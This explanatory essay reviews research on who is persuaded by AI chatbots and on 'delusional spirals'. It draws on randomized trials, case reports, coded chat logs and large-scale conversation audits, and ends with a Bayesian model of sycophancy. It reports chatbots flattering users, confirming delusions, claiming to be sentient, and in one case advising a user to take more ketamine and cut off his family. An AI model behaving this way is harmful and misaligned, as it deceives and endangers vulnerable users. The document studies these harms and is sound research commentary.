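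A chatbot can rephrase a point that someone has misunderstood, so it probably narrows differences in how well people understand an argument. If McGuire was right, the remaining differences would mostly be in how readily people accept the argument, and those less able to judge it would be persuaded more by a conversation with a chatbot than by an op-ed.

Later researchers tried to measure susceptibility by questionnaire. Maurits Kaptein and colleagues asked people how they respond to particular tactics, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. They scored each tactic separately, so their scale mainly measures traits tied to particular tactics. In 2018, David Modic and colleagues published a broader scale designed with scams in mind. It includes traits such as self-control and sensation-seeking, which could make someone send money to a fraudster without making them more likely to accept a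 political argument.

Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) studied how people respond to political information they disagree with. Unexpectedly, they found that agreeable people were more likely to resist persuasion. Narcissism and psychopathy were associated, to some extent, with greater susceptibility.

None of these traits has strongly predicted attitude change, and a weak predictor doesn't help a persuader much. Suppose a message moves people 5 points on average and susceptibility has a standard deviation of 3 points. If a questionnaire correlated with susceptibility at 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth would move about 5.5 points. A persuader who knew everyone's true susceptibility could pick out a tenth who would move about 10.3 points. People could therefore differ considerably in susceptibility even if no one can identify the most persuadable in advance.

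### Who moves more in conversations with AI

Several experiments from 2026 directly tested what predicts persuasion by AI. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three anonymized drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and real market data supported more than one. People whose first ranking differed more from the AI's moved further towards it, even though they judged the AI's advice less correct.

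That result partly follows from how movement is measured. Someone who already agrees with the AI can't move closer to it. The same ceiling complicated the comparison of AI with human persuaders. If people ranked the stocks again at random, those who had started with the reverse of the AI's ranking would move closer to it on average, and those who had started in full agreement would move away. Every participant talked with an AI that argued for a ranking, so the experiment has no control group to show how much rankings change without persuasion.

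How far someone's view is from the AI's position is also different from how strongly they hold it. Two people may both rate a policy at 20 out of 100, one after years of campaigning against it and the other after a few seconds' thought. The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues can't show how a strongly held view affects persuasion, because its participants had no prior opinion.

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people a little. Rahman and colleagues found signs that people who rated their investment expertise lower were more susceptible, but this was an exploratory analysis of a small sample. Similarly, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Knowledge of AI may not protect people at all. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants who rated their AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but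 relied on it more in their decisions. People who use AI often may be used to following its answers, or people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their ability to spot a bad argument. The investment and flood-barrier studies both used self-ratings, so neither can distinguish real knowledge from confidence.

Trust has the most direct support as a predictor, because Yazan and colleagues found that it predicted both persuasion and reliance. But they measured trust after the conversation, and people whom the assistant had convinced would probably call it trustworthy, so trust could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. Contextualization and warmth also did not change persuasion through trust. In the stock-ranking experiment, framing the AI's arguments around participants' demographics and values raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. Their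 ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, correctness and quality did not detectably change, so an AI can evidently be more persuasive without people trusting it more.

The evidence on age is thin. The age difference that Hackenburg and Margetts found was one comparison among several, and it concerned tailored written messages, not conversations. The exploratory analysis of the four-week ChatGPT trial described below linked age to emotional dependence on the chatbot, which is different from a change of opinion.

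Most of these studies also observe each person only once, so they cannot show whether the same people are persuaded repeatedly. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 conversation turns in which each participant talked with one of four language models over four weeks. The researchers recorded personality and demographic data, and measured persuasion after each session. The data could show whether people whose views shift in the first week continue to shift. But each participant discussed only one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation), so the data can't show whether people who are persuaded on one topic are also persuaded on others, the question Janis and Hovland asked.

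### How unequal exposure is

Researchers can record what people encounter online much more easily than they can estimate susceptibility, and they find very large differences in exposure. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, linked 16,442 active Twitter accounts to American voter records and followed them from August to early December 2016. They counted a political link as an exposure if someone the account followed had posted it. They classified whole sites rather than individual stories, labeling a site fake news if it lacked the editorial processes that make news reliable.

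One percent of the accounts, about 164, received 80 percent of the exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1 percent, about 16, made nearly 80 percent of the shares. The median member of the 1 percent had almost 4,700 exposures to political links a day, compared with 49 for the median account. Reading 4,700 posts at five seconds each would take six and a half hours, so these figures must overstate what people read. Grinberg and colleagues also think that many of the most extreme accounts were partly automated.

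"Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election" estimates that, excluding extreme accounts, the average person saw about 10 links to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign, assuming that people see 5 percent of what appears in their feeds. Political interest strongly increased this exposure. People with ten times as many political links in their feeds had about twice the share of fake news among those links, and so about twenty times as many fake news links.

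The study also separates exposure from response, at least for sharing. Among people who shared any political links, fewer than 5 percent of those on the left or in the centre ever shared a fake news source, compared with 11 percent on the right and 21 percent on the extreme right. But people on the right also encountered more fake news, so this gap doesn't by itself show that they were more susceptible. When Grinberg and colleagues compared how often people shared a link after exposure to a source that matched their politics, they found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives, or between fake and genuine news sources.

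The group difference therefore seems to come mostly from what people saw, which fits Coppock's explanation of why groups disagree. However, the analysis leaves out the extreme accounts, where most of the exposure and sharing occurred. It also measures sharing, which doesn't reliably show whether someone believes a story.

Emotional use of chatbots is also concentrated. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support, expressing affection and showing signs of dependence. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages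 on at least one day.

Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical cue in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Because this comparison includes only heavy users, it doesn't measure how concentrated the cues were among all ChatGPT users, who numbered over 400 million a week at the time. It does show that heavy use and emotional use are different, because most of the heaviest voice users rarely expressed emotion to the chatbot. Power users triggered every cue more often than the random sample did, but the rate was more than double for only some cues.

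Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. Most showed stable or falling rates of emotional cues, and a minority showed rising rates. If talking with a chatbot steadily made everyone more emotionally engaged, most users' rates would have risen. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the increases.

### Why choosing to be exposed confuses the two

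People who spend hours with a chatbot or follow dozens of dubious news accounts have usually chosen to do so, and the reasons for that choice may also affect their beliefs directly. Suppose that each video claiming a medicine is poison moves any viewer half a point towards that claim. One person happens to see two videos and moves one point. Another has had a bad experience with a doctor, which moves her 20 points on its own and also leads her to watch 40 videos, which move her another 20. If a researcher divides each person's total change by the number of videos, the first appears to move half a point per video and the second a full point, so the second looks twice as susceptible even though each video affected them equally.

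The opposite mistake is also possible. If the videos had no effect, the second person would still have moved 20 points while watching 40 of them, and someone looking only at exposure might attribute the change to the videos. Susceptibility and exposure may also increase each other, since someone who finds the first few videos convincing will probably look for more. Exposure is then partly a result of susceptibility, so there is no simple answer to which of the two is responsible.

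In an initial sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues. They concluded that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice, which would explain most of the gap.

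The assignment was part of a randomized trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

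Participants' time with the chatbot varied much more than the instructions required. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but one participant averaged 27.7. Those who used it more ended the study lonelier, less sociable, more dependent on the chatbot and more prone to compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier answers to the same questions. The decline in sociability and the rise in dependence were statistically significant among the heaviest users.

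The study did not assign how long each participant used the chatbot, however, so these results have the same weakness as the videos example. A participant who had just lost a job or a partner might have talked to the chatbot more and seen fewer friends, even if the chatbot had no effect. Phang and colleagues found that people who were less sociable at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so some of the difference in exposure was linked to differences that existed before the study. Time spent was more strongly correlated with the change in sociability (−0.22), but this accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that change. Less sociable people also tended to become slightly more sociable by the end, the opposite of what we would expect if isolation and chatbot use simply reinforced each other. The researchers suggest that this may only be regression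 to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when people are measured again.

Adjusting for starting levels does not fully solve the problem and may hide an effect. The researchers first measured dependence and compulsive use after a week of chatbot use, so if some people became dependent within days, their starting levels would already include that dependence.

The random assignments don't isolate the effect of time either. People assigned to the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so the voice increased exposure. But it may affect how people feel in other ways, which could also explain a difference between the two groups. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

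Some personal characteristics predicted worse outcomes even after adjustment for time spent, which suggests they reflect susceptibility more than exposure. People who had already used companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, ended up more dependent, as did people who trusted ChatGPT more. But these analyses were exploratory, and the researchers measured trust only at the end. People who had used companion chatbots had also chosen to do so, so their susceptibility may have led to that use or resulted from it.

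The trial probably included few people with the habits that worry researchers most. Its heaviest user spent about five times as long with the chatbot as the average participant, whereas the median member of Grinberg and colleagues' top 1 percent received nearly a hundred times as many political links as the median account. Researchers would find it hard to justify assigning people hours of daily chatbot use that they suspect is harmful. They could instead recruit volunteers who already use a chatbot heavily and limit the time of some of them, chosen at random. If the limit reduced their dependence or changed their beliefs, that would be an effect of exposure, though only for people who had chosen heavy use and were willing to cut back.

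## How many chatbot users are drawn into false beliefs

The heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, whereas Tom Millar, a 53-year-old former prison officer in Sudbury, Canada, spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT. The news agency AFP interviewed him for *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026), published in The Straits Times. He started using the chatbot in 2024 to write letters for a compensation case over post-traumatic stress disorder. In April 2025 he asked it about the speed of light, and he recalls it replying that nobody had ever thought of things that way.

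Within weeks Millar had submitted dozens of papers on black holes, neutrinos and the Big Bang to academic journals. He wrote a book of nearly 400 pages on his theory of the universe, spent US$10,000 of his savings on a telescope and applied to succeed Pope Francis. A hospital twice admitted him to its psychiatric ward against his will, and his wife left him that September. About a month later he began to question what was happening. He no longer thinks he is a scientific genius, but he is broke and suffers from depression.

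Psychiatrists have begun to publish similar cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development and deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

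He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, although staff there gave him sedatives against his will. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. His symptoms faded after he went home, and seven months later he had none and was working full time. Both men started with an everyday writing task, and within weeks each believed he had made a discovery of world importance. But Millar had a history of post-traumatic stress, while Østergaard's patient had no personal or family history of mental illness. Neither case can show whether the man would have become ill without a chatbot.

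### Spirals, delusions and diagnoses

In what many people call a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over a long conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) define this mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In their model, a user gives some probability to a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous, and revises it after each reply from the chatbot. The user is in a spiral if that probability rises as the conversation goes on. The spiral is catastrophic if the probability reaches 99 percent within 100 rounds, a level at which someone might act dangerously, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

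A user can meet this definition without being ill. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, which American psychiatrists use, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Someone who becomes 99 percent sure that a vaccine is dangerous, then drops the idea when a doctor explains the evidence, has been through a catastrophic spiral but has not had a delusion. Someone may also have a delusion without a spiral, for example if he was already convinced that the neighbours were spying on him before he ever used a chatbot.

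Psychosis is broader still, because it can also include hallucinations and disorganized thought. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "AI delusions" rather than "AI psychosis". Hudon and Stip (2025) use "AI psychosis", but only as a descriptive label, not as a proposed diagnosis. A count of people with signs of psychosis will therefore include some who never went through a spiral with a chatbot and miss some who did.

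### Nineteen chat logs

Moore and colleagues studied these exchanges using chat logs from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They recruited participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

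The researchers read samples of the logs and, with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team, wrote 28 codes. Each code describes something that can occur in a single message, such as a user treating the chatbot as a person or a chatbot explaining away evidence against the user's theory. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic and platonic attachment, delusional content, harm to oneself or others, and mental health. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. Most codes were applied to a message at a score of 7 or higher, but those concerning harm required at least a 9.

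Nine of the 19 participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Six performed rituals, such as a special greeting to verify the chatbot's identity. Four believed that they had supernatural powers, and three believed that someone was watching them. One of the 19 participants died by suicide. In every log the user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or to ideas in the chat.

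The percentages are probably too high. To check the model, three people independently coded each of 560 messages. In the half that the researchers had drawn at random, the model marked the code being checked as present 49 times, while a majority of the human raters did so only 25 times. The researchers also reviewed every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Three participants account for 57 percent of the messages.

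These logs cannot be used to estimate how common spirals are. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no evidence of delusions, so all 19 participants showed such evidence by design. They note that the participants were willing and able to report harm, that the logs often don't cover a person's whole history with chatbots, and that they had no medical records. They also warn against using the codes to pick out delusional conversations, because many of the coded behaviors also occur in harmless ones. Suppose, for example, that one user in 10,000 goes through a spiral, and that all of these users treat the chatbot as a person, as do 5 percent of other users. Only about one in 500 of the people who treat it as a person would be in a spiral.

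### Reports to a support organization

Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project told the Canadian news site The Logic that the project had referred 12 of the 19 participants and had helped 357 people since he started it in March 2025. An earlier article in The Logic reported more than 240 documented cases, and Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier count of almost 300. The reports come from 22 countries and include 15 suicides, 90 hospitalizations and six arrests, according to a Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News (2026).

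These are counts of reports. The project's staff and volunteers look for stories on Reddit and other forums, and send questionnaires to the people affected or to worried friends and relatives. The total therefore depends on how many people have heard of the project and are willing to write to it, and it would grow with publicity even if spirals became no more common. People with severe episodes also have more reason to come forward. If the 90 hospitalizations are among roughly 350 cases, about a quarter of the people reported to the project were hospitalized, but the share may be far lower among everyone who has been through a spiral.

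In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Allan Brooks, who works for the project and once believed that he had made a mathematical discovery with ChatGPT, divides the delusions in its support group into three kinds: those about maths and logic, spiritual ones, and those about persecution, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict. This is a useful description of the group's roughly 400 members, but it may not fit people whose false beliefs did them little harm, because they probably don't join a support group.

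Medical records avoid some of these problems because patients do not have to seek out a campaign to be counted. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These records still depend on the patient mentioning the chatbot and the psychiatrist writing it down, and some of the harms may not be false beliefs.

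### Rates in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that were not truly their own, or taking actions that did not reflect their values. The potential for false beliefs, which they call reality distortion potential, is the most relevant here.

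A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on a four-level scale. The table summarizes the levels for reality distortion, with examples from the researchers' instructions to the model.

| Level | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Tells a user worried about a brain tumour that headaches have many causes, and recommends seeing a doctor |
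| Mild | Lets minor errors or doubtful claims pass | Answers a question about 5G towers and COVID by mentioning researchers who have "raised concerns" |
| Moderate | Supports questionable beliefs, either repeatedly or once when the stakes are high | Agrees that a neighbour could be spying on the user through a television |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or dangerous conspiracy theories as fact | Praises a user for decoding the symbols of the QAnon conspiracy theory over 50 or more messages |

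Role-play did not count if the user knew it was role-play, and a conversation could receive a lower rating if the user pushed back. But the scale covers more than delusions: a chatbot that assures a user that an acquaintance "definitely" wants her also counts as distorting reality, because it can't know what the acquaintance feels. Claims about other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject in conversations rated moderate or severe. Some severe conversations involved government surveillance or divine identity, but others may have involved overconfident claims about what a boyfriend thinks or feels.

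The model rated 0.076 percent of conversations severe, or about 1,140 in the sample. In 0.048 percent, or about 720, it found signs that the distortion had actually occurred. These signs included users saying that the chatbot had opened their eyes, or acting on a false belief by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, meaning that the user was in an acute crisis or had little capacity to cope, but this doesn't imply that the user held a false belief.

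The researchers looked for realized distortion in every conversation with moderate or severe potential for it, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 would not give the share of severe cases that were realized. Their detailed analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 of these conversations. If those were all such conversations in the sample, about one in ten showed signs that the user had adopted the belief.

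The remaining nine in ten are hard to interpret. Some users will not have believed the false claim the chatbot confirmed. Others may have believed it without saying so, or acted on it after closing the chat, which is why Sharma and colleagues regard 0.048 percent as a probable lower bound. Still others may have held the belief for years, in which case the chatbot endorsed it but did not draw them into it.

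Sharma and colleagues published rates by topic only for all three kinds of potential harm combined, and these rates varied widely. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with about 5 percent of those about society and culture or about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software. The overall rate is low partly because software accounted for about 40 percent of all conversations. People who use Claude only to write code therefore face a much lower risk than people who use it to talk about a failing marriage.

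Potential harm was also more common in conversations where the user was more vulnerable, more emotionally attached to the chatbot, more dependent on it, or more inclined to treat it as an authority. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, signs of actual harm also increased with each of these factors, most strongly with attachment and deference to authority. This suggests the cases are concentrated among certain people. However, the same model rated both the user's state and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings and exaggerated the connection.

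The researchers compared the model's ratings with a human's on 50 conversations, each rated on all seven scales. The two ratings matched exactly in 74 percent of cases and were within one level of each other in 96 percent. Errors of one level matter a great deal for the severe category, because moderate conversations outnumber severe ones by about five to one. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate conversations severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total, although severe conversations wrongly rated moderate would offset some of them.

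The initial filter caused a smaller error. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12 percent of those with moderate or severe potential, so the published rates are probably a little low. The researchers checked the ratings of realized harm less thoroughly, adjusting the model's instructions until its ratings matched their own on a handful of examples. The sample is so large that chance barely affects the results, and the 95 percent interval for realized distortion is 0.045 to 0.052 percent. That interval doesn't reflect mistakes in the ratings.

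Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users. Rates may also change over time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models or the users had changed, and people who leave ratings are not typical users.

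### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users and of messages that show possible signs of three problems. The news site The Decoder applied the user shares to about 800 million weekly users to get the numbers in the last column of the table.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
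|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |

None of these rows counts people whom a chatbot drew into a false belief. People can rely emotionally on a chatbot without believing anything false, and psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots. OpenAI notes that such symptoms occur in every society and that some will inevitably appear among so many users. Its system might also miss someone like Allan Brooks if a conversation about a supposed mathematical discovery contained no obvious sign of illness. The 560,000 is about 1,600 times the number of people the Human Line Project has helped, which is unsurprising because the first figure comes from an automated search of all users and the second includes only people who made contact.

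False positives could also account for much of the total. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that one user in 10,000 really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detection system caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged six in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 0.07 percent of users, as OpenAI's did, but about seven in eight of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI does not give its system's error rates in its post, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

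Even among users flagged for psychosis or mania, or for emotional attachment, most messages probably showed no sign of the problem. If the users flagged for psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages showed such signs, since 0.01 percent of messages and 0.07 percent of users were flagged. If they sent ten times as many, it would be about one in 70. For emotional attachment, the figures are one in five and one in 50. Similarly, in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected, 15.5 percent of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

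A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure would still be 0.07 percent if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6 percent if different people did each week. A yearly figure near 0.07 percent would suggest a small group with lasting problems, while one near 3.6 percent would suggest many brief episodes or many false alarms.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65 percent. This estimate is about ChatGPT's replies to people who show these signs, and better replies don't necessarily change how many people show them.

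### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not users, so their figures need a similar conversion. This one is hypothetical. Suppose that a million people each have 30 conversations a month with a chatbot, and that 0.076 percent of those conversations are severe, as in the Claude sample. That makes 22,800 severe conversations among 30 million. If they are spread independently, so that every conversation carries the same risk whoever is having it, the chance that a given user has at least one is

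1 − (1 − 0.00076)³⁰ ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3 percent. If each affected user instead has ten severe conversations, there are only 2,280 such users, or about 0.23 percent. The table gives the number of affected people per million under these and one more extreme assumption, with the same calculation for signs of realized distortion.

| How the conversations are spread | Severe potential | Signs of realized distortion |
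|---|---|---|
| Independently | 22,600 (2.3%) | 14,300 (1.4%) |
| Ten for each affected user | 2,280 (0.23%) | 1,440 (0.14%) |
| All thirty of each affected user's | 760 (0.076%) | 480 (0.048%) |

Independence is the least plausible assumption, because the rates depend on topic, vulnerability and attachment, and someone who is isolated and attached to a chatbot this week will probably still be next week. The emotional cues that Phang and colleagues counted in ChatGPT conversations also clustered in a small share of heavy users. So the share of people affected in a month is probably well below 2.3 percent.

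But ten severe conversations per person may be too many, because a whole spiral can take place in a single conversation. The longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs has 5,067 messages, and five participants supplied only one conversation each. Sharma and colleagues would have counted each of these conversations once, the same as a 20-message chat in which Claude endorsed one conspiracy theory. They also don't report how many conversations a typical user has, so the figure of 30 is a guess.

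Anthropic could answer much of this question by counting severe conversations per user. If having one severe conversation did not make another more likely, only about one in 90 users who had one in a given month would have another that month. If severe conversations cluster in a few people, the share would be far higher. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, partly to protect privacy, and recommend that future research follow users across several conversations.

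Even a count of affected people would not show that persuasion has a heavy tail, because that depends on how far those people moved and how far everyone else did. Suppose the chatbot moved the 0.23 percent of users in the middle row fifty points each towards a false belief, adding about 0.11 points to the average across all users. That group would account for more than half of the total effect if the other users moved 0.1 points on average, but only about a tenth if they moved one point. Counts of severe conversations don't measure either movement, because nobody recorded what users believed before they started or what comparable people believed without a chatbot.

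## Whether the chatbot causes the false belief

Three explanations fit a case like that of Tom Millar, the former prison officer who came to believe he had a new theory of the universe. ChatGPT may have created the belief, so that without it he would never have thought himself a scientific genius. It may have amplified an idea that was already forming and would otherwise have faded. Or he may have been falling ill anyway, and the illness only showed itself in his conversations with the chatbot. As a precedent for this third explanation, Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper on a delusion common in schizophrenia, that a machine is influencing the patient, for example through invisible wires connected to the bed, and few people would blame the machines of that time for the illness.

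| If the chatbot | Without it, the person would | As chatbot use spreads |
|---|---|---|
| created the belief | hold no such belief | more people develop delusions |
| amplified the belief | hold it weakly or drop it | about as many people have odd ideas, but more become convinced of them |
| only displayed an illness | fall ill anyway, with other delusions | delusions involve chatbots more often but are no more common |

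### Ordinary rates of psychosis

If psychosis shows up in chats but chatbots don't cause it, their users should develop it about as often as anyone else. Estimates vary several-fold with place, age and definition, but epidemiologists commonly find around 25 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. Around four people in 1,000 live with such a disorder in a given year. The table applies these round figures to 800 million people, the number of weekly ChatGPT users used for the previous section's estimates.

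| | People |
|---|---|
| Expected new psychotic disorders in a year | 200,000 |
| Expected to be living with one in a given year | 3,200,000 |
| Users OpenAI flags for possible psychosis or mania in a week | 560,000 |
| People the Human Line Project has helped since March 2025 | 357 |

OpenAI's figure is about a sixth of the number of users we would expect to have a psychotic disorder even if chatbots were harmless. The figure alone is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT makes people ill, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. Most people with a psychotic disorder have no obvious symptoms in a given week, and many who do would not reveal them to a chatbot. The figure also includes mania, which the expected number mostly leaves out, and many of the flags may be false. ChatGPT's users may also be younger than the general population, and psychosis most often begins in early adulthood.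 Any of these could change the comparison severalfold.

The Human Line Project's cases are equally inconclusive. Each year, 200,000 users are expected to develop psychosis for other reasons, and a few hundred of them could easily have been talking to a chatbot at the time by coincidence. But with so many other cases, real harm could also go unnoticed. If chatbots caused 10,000 extra cases a year among 800 million users, the rate would rise from 25 to 26.25 per 100,000. In a country of 10 million people who all used chatbots, new cases would rise from 2,500 to 2,625 a year. Chance alone moves such a total by about 50, and a change in how doctors record diagnoses could move it further.

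A spiral need not amount to an illness. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that delusional beliefs are relatively common in the general population. Clinical delusions differ in how firmly people hold them and how much they preoccupy and distress people. If chatbots mainly turn mild odd ideas into firm ones, many of the people affected may never see a psychiatrist.

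### Cases with and without earlier illness

Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Østergaard's patient, who developed mania while writing his thesis, had no history of mental illness either.

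Such cases don't clearly favour creation over display. Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, so display would also produce many cases without earlier illness. Østergaard's patient was also in his twenties, a common age for a first episode of mania. Mania makes people sleep less and write more, so his intense use of ChatGPT may have been an early symptom. Torres was already taking ketamine, which can cause psychotic symptoms. His case is better evidence of a different harm, because the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine could worsen an illness whatever had started it.

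Clinicians disagree about which explanation is most likely. Mehta and colleagues raise the possibility that psychotic episodes that begin during chatbot use might have unfolded similarly whatever the chatbot wrote, citing a 2025 case report by Pierre and colleagues. Hudon and Stip instead apply the stress-vulnerability model, in which illness appears when stress is too great for a person's existing vulnerability, and treat the chatbot as one source of stress. Dohnány and colleagues compare exchanges between user and chatbot to *folie à deux*, in which two people who are close build up a shared delusion. In the last two accounts, the chatbot contributes to the illness, but the person's own susceptibility or beliefs matter too.

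### How agreement could turn doubt into certainty

The *folie à deux* account describes a feedback loop. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has doubts about the flu vaccine. The chatbot tends to agree with users, partly because developers train it on ratings from people who like agreement, so it answers with a report of a child who had a severe allergic reaction. She takes the report as new evidence about vaccines, although the chatbot chose it because of what she had written. Her doubt grows, she makes a stronger claim in her next message, and the chatbot supports that too.

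Chandra and colleagues turned this loop into a mathematical model. Their user starts with a 50 percent belief that vaccines are dangerous, which in the model is false. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks danger 60 percent likely, she voices the doubt 60 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new reports on vaccines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
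3. The chatbot mentions one report. An impartial reply picks one at random and describes it accurately. A sycophantic reply is whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A reply that suggests danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A reassuring reply divides those odds by 1.5. The table follows a user who voices the doubt every time and always gets agreement.

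| Round | Belief before | Odds after the reply | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.38 | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 5.06 | 84% |

After 12 such replies she is more than 99 percent sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. Her only error in reasoning is treating the chatbot's agreement with her as evidence.

They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several rates of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare (the numbers above imply fewer than 1 percent of conversations). They were significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of users spiralled. A chatbot that invented claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer than a sycophantic one did, so in the model sycophancy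 does harm beyond that of false information.

### Identical people, different outcomes

Every user in these simulations starts with the same belief and revises it by the same rule, yet their beliefs end up far apart. When the chatbot always agrees, after three rounds about one user in five is 77 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, another one in five is 23 percent sure, and the rest are at 40 or 60 percent. They differ only in the opinions they happened to voice. The outcome is therefore concentrated in some users even though all are equally susceptible.

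Small differences in starting belief matter even more. The table gives the share of users who eventually become convinced of the false claim when the chatbot always agrees, calculated from the same numbers.

| Starting belief in the false claim | Share who become convinced |
|---|---|
| 23% | 3% |
| 31% | 10% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 74% |

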